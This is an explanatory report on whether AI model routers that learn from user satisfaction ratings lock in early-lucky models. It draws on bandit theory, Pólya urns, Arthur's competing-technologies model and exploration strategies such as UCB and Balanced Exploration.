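# Whether Routing by User Satisfaction Locks In Early Winners Among AI Models

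## How a router learns from user satisfaction, and what lock-in would mean

A router is software that decides which of an AI service's models answers each request. The models are mostly large language models, which write text in reply to a prompt, and they differ considerably in what they do well and what they cost. Running the largest model in a provider's collection can easily cost more than ten times as much as running the smallest (Woisetschläger, Mammadli and colleagues, 2026, *Cost-Optimal LLM Routing with Limited User Feedback under User Satisfaction Guarantees*). A provider that sends every request to one model therefore tends to overpay on easy questions or do badly on hard ones.

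Many routers learn only once, from test questions that every model has answered. Satisfaction-driven routing keeps learning while in use, and sends more traffic to the models that users have rated well, kept using or otherwise shown they liked. OpenAI said the router it launched with GPT-5 learns from, among other things, when users switch models. Arena's *Introducing Max* presents a router that draws on more than five million votes from people comparing models' answers.

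A router of this kind partly produces the evidence it learns from, because a model that does well in its first weeks gets more traffic and therefore more feedback. A model that starts badly gets less of both, so there may never be enough feedback to show that the bad start was a fluke. Early luck is chance variation in the first ratings, users or placements a model receives. The dispute is over whether it can determine which model people end up using.

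### One request, from prompt to reaction

Suppose a user asks an assistant to explain a clause in a rental contract. The router described in *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) first converts the prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A small neural network then uses those numbers to assign each available model a probability, called its propensity for that request, such as 60% for model A, 30% for B and 10% for C. While the router is learning, it picks a model at random according to these propensities.

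If the router draws model A, A writes the answer, and the user may or may not react. If the router receives a score, it adjusts its network so that it sends similar prompts to A more often after a good score and less often after a poor one. It receives no score for B or C, because neither of them answered. This is one-sided feedback, which researchers also call bandit feedback. Once training ends, this particular router stops drawing at random and sends each prompt to the model with the highest probability.

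### The signals, and how few there are

The most obvious signal is the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer in ChatGPT, Claude or Microsoft Copilot, but few people press it. Woisetschläger and colleagues put the share of requests that receive explicit feedback below 5%. One of their sources, *From Metrics to Meaning* by Zhao, Patterson and colleagues, reports that users of a single Amazon chatbot rated 58 of 1,413 answers (about 4%) in one month and 212 of 6,616 (about 3%) in the next.

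Other studies found even lower rates of feedback. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) counted ratings on about 200 of 36,000 turns (0.6%) with a coding assistant that Google provides to its own developers. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found 65 dislikes in 40,000 conversations with a large Chinese assistant. Its explanation is that pressing the button does almost nothing to help the user finish the task.

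So operators also look at what users do next. In the same 40,000 conversations, Hong and colleagues found 10,337 cases where a user repeated the question and 4,773 where the user rephrased it, more than 200 for every dislike. Operators can also use the wording of follow-up messages. Nam and colleagues ran an automatic sentiment check on developers' messages and got a positive or negative reading for about 8% of turns, more than 13 times as many as the buttons gave. In a hand-checked sample, the software's label matched the human label three times in four.

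Bae, Son and Lee (2026), in *Learning to Route and Schedule LLMs from User Retrials*, build a router that learns only from whether users retry. It counts users who ask again as dissatisfied and users who move on as satisfied. The second assumption is less reliable, because disappointed users also leave. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) explains that only 1.25% of user messages in its data contain positive feedback because satisfied users often just leave. But when Hong and colleagues sampled 2,000 complaints, they found that over 83% of the conversations ended immediately after the assistant responded poorly to the complaint. A router that treats leaving as a sign of satisfaction would count those conversations as successes.

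A service can also show two answers side by side and ask which is better. *LLM Routing with Dueling Feedback* (2025) builds a router on such votes, using the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, in which each answer has a hidden score and the chance that it wins depends on how far its score exceeds the other's. If the scores are r₁ and r₂, the first answer wins with probability

e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂).

Unlike a thumbs-up, a vote compares two models on the same prompt with the same user. But it requires a second answer and some patience from the user, and it gives no information about any third model. As a compromise, Bae and colleagues suggest showing one answer most of the time and two when the router needs more feedback.

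Users who give ratings are also an odd sample. More than 80% of the ratings of Amazon's chatbot were negative, while *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that about three-quarters of the ratings of Anthropic's Claude in October and November 2024 were positive. The raters chose themselves in both cases, so the gap does not show that Claude's users were that much happier. A router only needs to compare models with one another, so this bias would do little harm if it affected every model equally, but it may not. After an update to the Amazon chatbot, the raw ratings suggested that answers had improved overall, while an estimate that Zhao and colleagues derived from automatic quality scores suggested they had got worse. That estimate rests on its own assumptions, so it does not prove the ratings wrong.

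Even perfect ratings would measure only what users think of an answer. Nam and colleagues point out that a developer may be happy with code that is subtly wrong, or annoyed by a correct reply they do not understand. The relevant measure for a router that learns from satisfaction is therefore the satisfaction rate, the share of a model's answers that would satisfy the users who receive them. A "better" model here means one with a higher satisfaction rate, not necessarily a more accurate one.

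### Routing as a bandit problem

The standard mathematical model of this situation is the multi-armed bandit. A gambler faces a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with different, unknown payout rates, and learns about a machine only by playing it. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, dates the study of such problems to a 1933 paper by Thompson. For a router, each model is an arm, each request is a pull, and the reward is the user's satisfaction. When the router also considers the prompt's content, the problem becomes a contextual bandit, and the best arm can differ between requests. The router might then send legal questions to one model and poetry to another, so an early lead can matter for one kind of request and not for the rest.

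A router exploits when it picks the model with the best average satisfaction so far, and explores when it picks another model to learn more about it. A greedy router only exploits. Exploration means that some users get answers from a model that looks worse on the evidence so far. SLARouter, by Woisetschläger and colleagues, explores at random with a probability that shrinks over time.

Regret measures how well a router strikes the balance. It is the satisfaction lost, summed over time, compared with always using the best model. Write μ* for the satisfaction rate of the best model and μ(t) for that of the model that answers request t. After T requests the regret is

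R(T) = [μ* − μ(1)] + [μ* − μ(2)] + … + [μ* − μ(T)].

Suppose model A satisfies 70% of users and model B satisfies 65%. A router stuck on B satisfies five fewer users per hundred requests than one that always uses A, or 50,000 fewer over a million requests. This shortfall is called regret, and here it is linear, meaning it grows in proportion to the number of requests. A router that splits its first 2,000 requests evenly and then settles on A loses about 50 satisfied users in total, however long it runs.

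But the router may not settle on A. If 3% of users leave a rating, those 2,000 requests yield about 30 ratings per model. Even if the raters are perfectly representative, the worse model will have the better record by luck roughly three times in ten.

Scarce feedback is a bigger problem when it covers only the model that answered. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (Wei, Pal and colleagues, 2026) studies a router that can collect feedback on only m of its T requests, and proves upper bounds on its regret. If each observation covers all K models, the bound grows in proportion to T/√m. If it covers only the model that answered, the bound is √K times higher, so with nine models it triples. These bounds are for the worst case, and actual losses may be far smaller.

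### Three loops that can feed an early lead

In a routing system, a model's success can lead to more success through at least three separate feedback loops, and a change that breaks one may not break the others.

The measurement loop arises because only the model that answers gets rated. A model that receives few requests has a record that hardly changes, so if the record starts out bad, it stays bad. Neither the models nor the users have changed. The router's estimate is wrong, and sending that model more requests would correct it.

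In the audience loop, early routing affects who uses the assistant later. *Bandit Learning with Positive Externalities* (Shah, Blanchet and Johari, 2018) analyses a platform where satisfied users make it more likely that users with similar tastes arrive next, such as a news site whose liberal articles attract more liberal readers. Similarly, if an assistant's router initially favours a model that is strong at code but clumsy at prose, programmers might stay and recommend the assistant to colleagues while novelists drift away. Later ratings may be sincere, but they come from an audience that the early routing helped select. Extra testing helps less here than in the measurement loop, because the people who would have preferred the other model have left.

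In the training loop, the models change. Developers can train models on users' conversations, as *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* does, and a model with more traffic then has more to learn from. An early winner may therefore become the better model even if it wasn't better at the start. Later ratings would correctly favour it, but they wouldn't show how good its rival could have become with the same data.

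The two loops can also operate at the same time. Liebowitz and Margolis's *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* describes a model by Robin Cowan in which rival technologies of unknown merit compete for users. Each trial of a technology improves it and reduces uncertainty about its quality, so the training loop and the measurement loop both favour whatever people tried first.

People may also copy one another's choices when they can see them, for example on a public leaderboard or in a list of the most popular models. This can happen without a router, but it can give one model the early traffic that the loops then increase.

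### Path dependence and lock-in

A process is path-dependent when its outcome depends on the order of early events and not only on the qualities of the options. For example, new railway lines have nearly always taken the gauge of the lines they connect to, even where engineers favoured another, according to the EH.net article *Path Dependence*.

Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, distinguishes processes that depend on the order of past events from those that depend only on how many of each kind occurred. The Pólya urn, where each ball drawn goes back with another of the same colour, is his example of the second kind. Early draws have a large effect, but rearranging them would change nothing. A greedy router is path-dependent in the strict sense, because the order of ratings can change the outcome. Suppose a new model would receive three good ratings and one bad one, while its rival averages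 60%. If the bad rating comes first, the new model's average is zero, so the router drops it and never receives the three good ratings. If the bad rating comes last, the new model averages 75% and keeps the traffic.

Page also distinguishes between history shaping particular outcomes and history shaping the long run, since it can do the first without the second. The gold strike at Sutter's Mill affected which parts of the American West filled up first, but people from Ohio would probably have reached California without it. Similarly, a model may lead for six months because of luck, then lose its lead as the router gathers more evidence. Users would be worse off only until then.

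Other leads last without harming users. Liebowitz and Margolis illustrate this with the VHS and Beta videotape formats. If the two were equally good, chance may have decided which one most shops stocked, and no buyer was worse off for it. Similarly, if two models have the same satisfaction rate, users are no worse off when one keeps its lead, though the other's developer may have a grievance.

The only harm left in dispute is a worse model's lasting lead. Lock-in here means that a worse model keeps most of the traffic and the routing process has no realistic way to correct this. Page defines lock-in more broadly, as any case where one choice has become better than the rest because enough people have already made it. That would include a model that became better than its rivals because it was trained on early traffic.

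Liebowitz and Margolis add a test that helps judge how far a router is at fault. If nobody could have known at the time that the losing option was better, they regard the result as regrettable but not inefficient. They call it a true failure only if some feasible arrangement would have identified the better option and led to its adoption, and they think such cases are hard to establish. For routing, the obvious candidate is exploration. Users stuck with a worse model lose out either way, but the loss was avoidable only if the benefit of finding the better model would have outweighed the harm done by searching for it.

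There are three views on whether routing by user satisfaction leads to lock-in. The first is that early luck becomes permanent, because without traffic, a model can't collect the ratings it needs to recover. The second is that the better model wins anyway, because users eventually notice real differences in quality and act on them. The third is that the outcome depends on how the router explores, not on feedback loops alone.

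## Why a router that never retests a loser can make early luck permanent

A greedy router corrects an average rating that is too high, but not one that is too low. If a run of good early ratings makes a model look better than it is, the router keeps using it, and further ratings bring its average down to where it should be. The router stops using a model whose average is too low, so it collects no new ratings that could raise that average.

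Operators have reasons to always pick the current favourite. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) point out in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* that exploration burdens the current user mainly for the benefit of later ones, and that it takes extra engineering.

### Two models, one answer each

Suppose model A satisfies 70% of users and model B satisfies 60%, and every user leaves a rating. A greedy router tries each model once, then always picks the one with the higher average rating and chooses at random when they tie.

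| First answer from A | First answer from B | Probability | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | Both averages are 100%, so either model can still win |
| Good | Bad | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | A keeps all the traffic |
| Bad | Good | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | B keeps all the traffic |
| Bad | Bad | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | The first model to satisfy a user keeps all the traffic |

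In the third row, A's average is zero. B's average will drift down towards 60%, but it can't reach zero because it includes one success, so the router never picks A again.

In the fourth row, the router picks a model by coin toss until one satisfies a user. B does so first with probability 0.6 / (0.7 + 0.6), or about 0.46, which adds 0.12 × 0.46 ≈ 0.055 to the probability that B is locked in. The worse model is therefore locked in at least 23.5% of the time, not counting cases where both models start well.

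Those cases add at least another six percentage points. B's average has a 0.2 chance of staying above 50% forever, counting from its first answer. There is a 0.3 chance that A starts with a success but its average later falls to 50% or lower. Both happen with probability 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, and B then ends up with all the traffic.

A router stuck on B satisfies ten fewer users per hundred requests than one that uses A. If many operators ran this router, they would average almost three fewer satisfied users per hundred requests. That gap would never shrink, so the total loss would grow in proportion to the number of requests, which is called linear regret.

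### Starting with more ratings

A sensible operator would collect several ratings of each model before dropping one. B's average will settle at 60%, so A is at risk if its early average is below that. The chance of this is about 10% if the router starts with 25 ratings of each model, and about 1% if it starts with 100. The router will then keep choosing B for as long as B's average stays above A's.

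Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, work out how this risk changes with the number of early ratings. In their model, customers arrive one at a time, see all earlier ratings of two products, choose one and rate it. If every customer picks the product with the better average, the crowd behaves exactly like a greedy router. Each product starts with N₀ ratings, and the true satisfaction rates differ by Δ. As long as neither rate is close to 0 or 100%, the probability that no customer ever picks the better product is at least of the order of

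(1/√N₀) × e^(−cN₀Δ²),

where c is a constant. When Δ is smaller than roughly 1/√N₀, the second factor hardly matters. The guaranteed risk then falls so slowly that it takes four times as many ratings to halve it. Leaving unknown constants aside, this slow decline lasts up to about 100 ratings per product for a gap of ten percentage points, and up to about 10,000 for a gap of one point.

The proof gets the formula by multiplying the probabilities of two independent events. First, the better product's early average must fall slightly below the worse product's true rate. An average of N₀ ratings often differs from the true rate by about 1/√N₀, so if the two products' true rates differ by no more than that, the chance of this doesn't shrink as N₀ grows. Second, the worse product's average must stay above the better product's early average through all its later ratings. The chance of this is proportional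 to the distance between the worse product's true rate and that early average, which is again about 1/√N₀.

Simulations by Banihashem and colleagues also produced significant failures when the products satisfied 55% and 45% of 1,000 customers, and when they satisfied 51% and 49%.

Customers may give a little-tested product the benefit of the doubt, so the same paper allows each customer to value a product anywhere within √(η/n) of its average rating, where n is its number of ratings and η sets how far opinions can differ from that average. With η = 1 and 25 ratings, a customer could value a product up to 20 points above or below its average. For any fixed η, the risk of failure stays above some positive level however many customers arrive, although that level falls exponentially as η rises. If customers are pessimistic to any degree, the guaranteed minimum risk is about the same as when they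 go by the plain average.

Optimism prevents failure only if it grows with the logarithm of the number of customers, as it does in a standard exploration algorithm. But only a small, steady share of customers needs to be that optimistic, because everyone else sees their ratings.

Adding rivals can increase the risk of locking in a worse product. With one good product and several slightly worse ones, the lower bound on that risk grows in proportion to the number of worse ones, up to one half, because any of them might have a lucky start.

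### When a newcomer has a weaker reputation

A model can lose permanently without receiving any bad early ratings. Suppose that before anyone has rated either model, users expect an established model to satisfy ten percentage points more people than a newcomer. Suppose also that each user picks the model with the higher expected satisfaction rate, given all the ratings so far. *Bandit Social Learning* proves that the newcomer then has at least a 10% chance of never being tried.

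Ratings of the established model raise or lower the lead users expect it to have over the newcomer. If their beliefs are right on average, these changes cancel out on average, so the mean expected lead stays at ten points. A user tries the newcomer only once the expected lead has fallen to zero or below. In all other cases, the lead is at most 100 points. For the mean to stay at ten, the newcomer must therefore go untried in at least 10% of cases.

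Many of these untried newcomers are worse, and users lose nothing by ignoring them. But unless the initial beliefs practically rule out a better newcomer, some are better, and the loss from ignoring those again grows in proportion to the number of users.

### When one model's ratings carry information about another

So far, the router could learn nothing about B from A's ratings. In practice it might, because two models from the same developer, for example, may have similar strengths. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo study when such links are enough for a greedy learner to succeed.

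The paper's answer depends on whether using a second-best model produces enough data to show that it is second-best. Suppose the satisfaction rates of A and B are known to add up to 130%. If the router gets stuck on B, its data will eventually show that B's rate is 60%, so A's must be 70%, and the router will switch. The paper calls a problem "self-identifiable" when this works for every inferior option. In such problems a greedy learner's regret grows only logarithmically, so its average loss per request shrinks towards zero.

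Without such knowledge, the router can't rule out that A satisfies only 50% of users. In that case B would be the best model, and B's users would react exactly as they do now. Slivkins and colleagues call this alternative a decoy. A router that acts as if the decoy were true will keep using B, and B's results will never contradict it. The paper proves that whenever a decoy exists, a greedy learner that starts with one sample of each option has some chance of getting stuck forever.

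Decoys are very common. In one standard model, each option's payoff is a weighted sum of its known features, so results for one option help predict results for others. Even in this model, almost every version of the problem has a decoy. When the learner can also use context, such as the content of a prompt, the problem may or may not have one.

The theorem guarantees only that the chance of getting stuck is above zero. Its lower bound shrinks exponentially as K/Γ² grows, where K is the number of options and Γ measures how far apart the possible satisfaction rates are. With ten models and a Γ of 0.1, that ratio is 1,000, so the guaranteed probability is practically zero. The actual probability can be far higher, as the two-model example shows, but the theorem doesn't prove that it is. The size of the probability matters because theorists count any positive chance of permanent failure as linear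 regret, however small the expected loss. With a one-in-a-million chance of being stuck with a model that is ten points worse, the expected loss is one satisfied user per ten million requests.

### Why users' own experiments may not be enough

People often attempt a task several times. For example, someone writing a CV with an AI assistant might try two or three times and keep the best version. They have a selfish reason to experiment with different models, because if one does well on the first attempt, they can use it for the rest. If thousands of users each experimented a little, the provider might not need to explore at all.

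*Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) examines this possibility and gives repeated use of AI as one motivation. In its model, each user makes a short series of choices (an "episode") between two options and then leaves. Users see the results of all earlier choices and plan their own episode as well as they can, whether they care about their total, best or worst result. Each attempt takes a little effort, and users can skip attempts.

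The paper defines a learning failure using a margin c and a number N. A failure occurs when the option that initially looked worse is actually better by at least c, neither option's true rate is within c of 0 or 100%, and users choose the better option at most N times in total, however many users arrive. The paper proves that if the cost of an attempt is small enough, failure has a positive probability for every episode length and every starting belief the model allows, so average regret grows linearly.

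Early luck can become permanent because many users won't experiment even a little. A user gains from trying a doubtful model only if good results would change what the user does in the rest of the episode. Suppose an established model has a long record of satisfying 60% of users, and a newcomer's first two answers both disappoint. If users initially considered every satisfaction rate equally likely for the newcomer, they now expect it to satisfy 25%. A user with three attempts could see at most two successes before the last attempt, which would raise the estimate only to 50%. That is still below 60%, so this user has nothing to gain from trying the newcomer.

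The next user sees the same record for the newcomer and makes the same calculation, so the record never changes. If thousands of users each experimented a little, the results would add up, but here each user does best by not experimenting at all. A newcomer that would satisfy 70% of users overall has a 9% chance of starting with two failures.

Longer episodes make this less likely. For a user with 20 attempts, the same calculation rules out the newcomer only after 13 failures in a row, which would happen about once in six million times to a model that succeeds 70% of the time. Users would probably give up sooner, since they would think a long run of successes unlikely. The paper's lower bound on the risk also falls exponentially with episode length, but it is not known how fast the true risk falls.

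If attempts are free and users can't skip them, a user who needs only one good answer and already has it doesn't care which model makes the next attempt. If such users choose at random, they try each model often enough for the group to learn which is better.

This result gives providers a reason not to rely entirely on users who switch models by hand, because those users may stop trying an unpopular model for the same reason a greedy router does.

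### Do real routers meet these assumptions?

The theorems assume that quality is fixed, that everyone sees the full history, and that past choices and their results are the only evidence besides any initial ratings or beliefs.

Fixed quality is unrealistic. Taberner-Miller (2026) notes in *ParetoBandit* that providers change models without notice and that new models arrive regularly. But this doesn't necessarily help a model that has lost its traffic. If the model improves, it gets no ratings that would show the improvement. It is more likely to regain traffic if the favourite gets worse, but a router that averages over its whole history responds slowly to the decline. Suppose B has 10,000 ratings averaging 60%, A is stuck at 50%, and B's true rate suddenly falls to 40%. B needs another 10,000 ratings before its average falls to A's.

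Taberner-Miller simulated a decline of this kind with a router that gradually discounts old results and retests neglected models. The simulation lowered the scores of one of three models by about 18% for 608 requests, then restored them. With a mid-range budget, the model's share of requests fell from 71% to 50% during the decline. Its share rose only to 54% in the 608 requests after it recovered. The delay did little harm to average quality, which returned to 97.5% of its earlier level. Still, the model lost traffic much faster than it regained it, even with retesting.

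Taberner-Miller found that a new model may also never be tried when existing models have strong records, because the router's usual bonus for uncertainty can be too small. The router therefore sends each newcomer 20 requests unconditionally. After that, it adopted a good, cheap newcomer in all 80 simulated trials. An AI judge scored every answer in these tests, so they don't show how well the method would work with rare and noisy human ratings.

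The assumption of a shared history fits a router better than it fits shoppers, because the router can store every rating it receives. Rare feedback doesn't weaken the argument, because a request without a rating leaves the averages unchanged. A router with few ratings stays longer in the early period, when luck matters most. For example, 2,000 requests might yield about 60 ratings, which is an average of two for each combination of three models and ten kinds of request. Wei and colleagues found that a router can learn well from limited feedback if it chooses which answers to get feedback on, but users decide which answers get ordinary ratings.

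Lock-in within one service does not imply lock-in across the market. Different companies' routers don't normally share ratings, so a model that is unlucky with one router may still do well with another.

Routers that aren't strictly greedy can also settle on a model too early. REINFORCE, for example, is a training method that makes choices more likely after they earn good rewards. According to the 2026 paper *Alliance of Stochastic Routing and Reinforcement Fusion for Multi-Model Reasoning*, routers trained this way can converge too soon on inferior models when rewards are noisy or delayed. Routers that learn only before launch have no feedback loop while in use, but if chance misled them during training, the mistake remains until someone retrains them.

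The easiest assumption for an operator to break is that there is no outside information, because it can test every model on the same questions before launch. Bao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *OrcaRouter*, did this with ten models and 5,000 prompts. Such a test gives each model a record without any traffic, and one unlucky answer among 5,000 hardly affects that record.

Routers that started with no information and were trained only on the chosen model's result for each prompt scored between 69.8 and 70.7 on a benchmark that combines accuracy and cost. Sending every request to DeepSeek-chat, the best single model in the pool, scored 70.3. One of these routers used only about two of the ten models, although it was designed to explore. The router that was first given every model's results on a separate set of prompts, and then learned only from the chosen model's results, scored 72.1.

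Concentration on one model doesn't necessarily indicate bad luck, though. When Bao and colleagues gave a router complete results but no information about the content of each request, it sent everything to DeepSeek-chat, which was the right choice given that it couldn't tell requests apart.

Tests before launch usually measure whether answers are correct, while the router is supposed to learn what satisfies users. If the tests underrate a model that users would like, a greedy router starts with thousands of results against that model and may never collect the user ratings that would correct the underestimate.

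## How satisfied users and their data can entrench the leader

A model that gains an early lead by luck can also keep it because its success changes the users (the audience loop) or the models (the training loop). Retesting a neglected model may then only confirm that its rival now satisfies more people.

### The Pólya urn

The Pólya urn is the simplest mathematical picture of such a process. An urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. The colours can stand for two equally good models, and each new ball for a satisfied user who makes the next user more likely to choose the same model.

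Suppose the first ball is red. The urn then holds two red balls and one black, so the chance of drawing red rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The chance of two reds in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and so is the chance of two blacks. The chance that the colours are level again after two draws is therefore also 1/3. Every possible split remains equally likely however long the process runs. After 98 draws, 95 red balls and 5 black are as likely as 50 of each.

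When the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the first draw moves red's share by 17 percentage points, while a draw from an urn of 1,000 balls moves it by less than a tenth of a point. The share therefore settles, but at a different level each time. Pemantle (2007), in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, reports that from this start the final share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The colour drawn first ends up with the majority three times in four. Once the urn holds 100 balls, the final share will be within ten points of the current one at least about 95% of the time, so models that start with an established following are less exposed to luck.

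Economists often call this lock-in, as Pemantle notes, though neither colour is worse than the other. The draws also look just like choices between two models of fixed but unequal appeal, so luck is hard to detect afterwards.

Pemantle also describes Friedman's urn, in which each draw adds balls of both colours but more of the colour drawn. The share then always returns to 50%, even if each draw adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and only one of the other. This seems to suggest that a trickle of support for the trailing model will undo any early lead. In practice the return can be absurdly slow. If each draw adds a balls of the drawn colour and b of the other, with a much larger than b, the imbalance shrinks roughly in proportion to

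n^(−2b/(a+b)),

where n is the number of draws. With nine balls and one, halving the imbalance takes about 32 times as many draws. With 1,000 and one, it takes more than 10¹⁵⁰ times as many. Nobody will run an AI service for that long.

### When popularity counts for more than its share

In the Pólya urn, a colour with twice as many balls is twice as likely to gain the next one. Weaker or stronger feedback can be modelled by making each colour's chance proportional to its number of balls raised to a power α, where α = 1 gives the Pólya urn. *Avoiding defeat in a balls-in-bins process with feedback* (Oliveira and Spencer, 2018) describes the outcome for two equal competitors. Their shares approach 50% each if α is below 1, but if α is above 1, one of them receives every new ball from some point on.

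With α = 2, this can happen very early. If the first ball is red, red's next chance is 4/5, and after another red it is 9/10. After that first red, there is a 54% chance that black never gains another ball. Recovery also gets harder as the urn fills. Oliveira and Spencer prove that for any α above 1/2, the chance that a colour with a given minority share ever takes a permanent lead falls exponentially as the number of balls grows.

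Real differences in quality between models considerably affect whether an early leader becomes entrenched. *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback* (2023) covers competitors of unequal "fitness", which here could mean that one model satisfies a larger share of the users who try it.

| Strength of feedback | Two equally good models | One model is better |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker than proportional (α < 1) | Each approaches half the users | The better model gets a larger, predictable share |
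| Proportional (α = 1) | Shares settle at random values | The better model's share approaches 100% |
| Stronger than proportional (α > 1) | One takes all, by luck | One takes all, and it may be the worse one |

Suppose model A satisfies 70% of the users who try it and model B satisfies 60%. Each user picks a model with probability proportional to its count of satisfied users raised to the power α, and both counts start at one. With α = 1/2, A ends up with about 58% of satisfied users. With α = 1, A's share approaches 100%, but B keeps gaining users, and its count grows roughly as A's raised to the power 6/7. When A has ten million satisfied users, B may well still have about a million. With α = 2, B eventually gets all new users about 43% of the time, or about 3% of the time if both counts start at 100.

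In these urns, a worse model can keep its lead forever only if feedback is stronger than proportional, so the premise that "popular models become more popular" is too vague to establish lock-in. The mathematics doesn't determine which value of α fits an AI assistant.

### Arthur's competing technologies

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) sets out an early version of the economic model Arthur published in 1989. Two technologies, A and B, compete for people who arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose once. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each adoption makes a technology more valuable to later adopters, for example because its makers learn from use. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption.

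The EH.net article *Path Dependence* gives a numerical example. Each person initially values their preferred technology at 10 and the other at 8, and each technology's value rises by 0.1 for every previous adopter. When A has 85 adopters and B has 60, a person who prefers B gets 8 + 8.5 = 16.5 from A and 10 + 6 = 16 from B, so they choose A. Once A leads by more than 20 adopters, every new adopter chooses A and its lead keeps growing.

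Before that point, the lead goes up or down by one with each new arrival, like winnings from betting on coin tosses. It is certain to eventually pass 20 in one direction or the other, after about 440 arrivals on average. A formula in *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives the chances when preferences are uneven. If 52% of people naturally prefer A, B still takes the market about 16% of the time, but if 55% prefer A, that falls to about 1.5%.

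The value of each technology rises only in proportion to its use, but the market still ends in monopoly because everyone takes the better offer, however small the difference. A lead of 21 adopters therefore sways everyone at once. If returns are constant or diminishing, the market splits evenly instead. Arthur adds that two technologies with increasing returns can also share the market if the gains from further use eventually run out. This matters for AI models because a developer probably learns less from the millionth conversation about rental contracts than from the thousandth.

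Arthur's model can also produce a bad outcome even when chance plays no part. Suppose everyone has the same preferences. A is worth 10 at first and gains 0.1 per adopter, while B is worth 4 and gains 0.3. Each would be worth 13 after 30 adopters, and after 90, B would be worth 31 and A 19. But the first person compares 10 with 4 and chooses A, and so does everyone after.

Liebowitz and Margolis object that B's owner could sell below cost at first and recover the money later. Arthur assumed that nobody owned the technologies, but AI models have owners, who can offer discounts or free access to attract early traffic. The EH.net article replies that this works only if someone knows that B will improve more with use, which people rarely know about a new product. The subsidy needed to bring anyone back to B also grows with A's lead, and Arthur concludes that small subsidies eventually have no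 effect.

### When satisfied users attract others like them

A router adds another complication, because it chooses the model on the user's behalf. Shah and colleagues study this case. In their model, each user visits once, and the probability that the next user prefers model a is

(S_a + θ_a)^α / Σ_j (S_j + θ_j)^α,

where S_a is the number of users that a has satisfied so far, θ_a is its initial popularity, and the sum in the denominator covers all models. The router can't see which model a user prefers. If it picks a model the user doesn't prefer, the user is certain to be dissatisfied. If it picks a preferred model a, the user is satisfied with probability μ_a.

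The paper's simulations use two models with μ = 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B, initial popularities of one, and α = 1. At the start, half of the users prefer each model, so A would satisfy 25% of all users and B 15%. If B happens to satisfy the first user, two-thirds of arriving users then prefer B, so A would satisfy about 17% and B 20%. After B satisfies two more users, A would satisfy 10% and B 24%.

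B is the better choice for the people now arriving, and the router's estimates could be perfectly accurate at every step. But a router that builds up B's audience will end up satisfying 30% of its users, while one that builds up A's audience can approach 50%.

#### Why a bonus for uncertainty isn't enough

The standard remedy for a greedy router is to give little-tested models a bonus. The upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm scores each model by

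average satisfaction + √(γ ln t / n),

where t is the number of requests so far, n is the number that this model has answered, and γ sets the size of the bonus. The router picks the model with the highest score. A neglected model's bonus keeps growing, so the router always comes back to it eventually. In an ordinary bandit problem, regret then grows only with ln T, where T is the total number of requests.

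Shah and colleagues prove that with these changing audiences, UCB may never obtain a success from the best model, which makes its regret linear. The router keeps retesting A, but both the retests and the arrivals who prefer A become rarer. Suppose that by the millionth request B has taken over and satisfied about 300,000 users, while A has satisfied nobody. Only about one arrival in 300,000 then prefers A, and that share keeps falling. With γ = 3, the value in the paper's simulations, the router will try A only about 77 more times in the next nine million requests. The chance that any of those tries succeeds is about one in 20,000.

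After that the odds get worse, because each tenfold increase in requests brings the same number of retests but divides the share of A's fans by about ten. The chances of success add up to a finite and possibly small total, so there is some probability that A never succeeds. The theorem doesn't give the size of that probability, which could be tiny for a router that starts with two large and loyal audiences.

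Haphazard experimentation doesn't solve the problem, even if there is more of it. Shah and colleagues also analyse a router that picks models at random for a while and then commits to whichever has the most successes. During the random phase, the audience evolves much like the balls in an urn. If α is above 1, one model can monopolise the audience by luck during a long trial, while a short trial gives too little evidence, so regret is linear whichever length the operator chooses.

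#### Balanced Exploration

The paper's remedy, Balanced Exploration, sends each request to the model that has satisfied the fewest users so far, until every model has reached a set number of successes. It then commits to the model that needed the fewest attempts to reach that number.

Keeping the two models' successes equal keeps the audience balanced, which makes the comparison fair. In the example, half of the arrivals still prefer A, so A needs about four requests per satisfied user and B needs about seven. For a service that expects a million requests, the settings used in the simulations require about 73 successes from each model, which takes roughly 290 requests for A and 490 for B. When the router commits to A, B's fans still make up half of the arrivals, but their share falls to a tenth once A has satisfied about 670 users.

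Some of this loss is unavoidable. To tell the models apart, any good algorithm must let B satisfy a number of users that grows with ln T, and those users bring in more people whom A can't satisfy. The table shows how regret grows with T, omitting constant factors.

| Strength of feedback | Best achievable | UCB | Random trial, then commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | ln T | ln T | ln T |
| 0 < α < 1 | T^(1−α) × (ln T)^α | T | At least T^(1−α) × (ln T)^(α/(1−α)) |
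| α = 1 | (ln T)² | T | At least T^0.375 in the example |
| α > 1 | (ln T)^α | T | T |

Balanced Exploration comes within a very slowly growing factor of the best achievable rate in every row. A refined version, which drops clearly inferior models during the trial, matches that rate. However, the refined version requires α and the initial popularities as inputs, and its performance in the simulations depended heavily on its settings.

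Weak feedback leads to higher regret than strong feedback, even for the best algorithm, because B's fans keep arriving for longer when A's successes attract few new users. Strong feedback quickly replaces the audience with people who like the chosen model, which helps the router if it has chosen well but does it serious harm if it has chosen badly.

The paper's ideal router ends up with an audience made up entirely of people who prefer A, because those who would have preferred B stop coming. By this standard, an assistant that kept its programmers and drove away every novelist could have very low regret, even though the novelists might not consider it a success.

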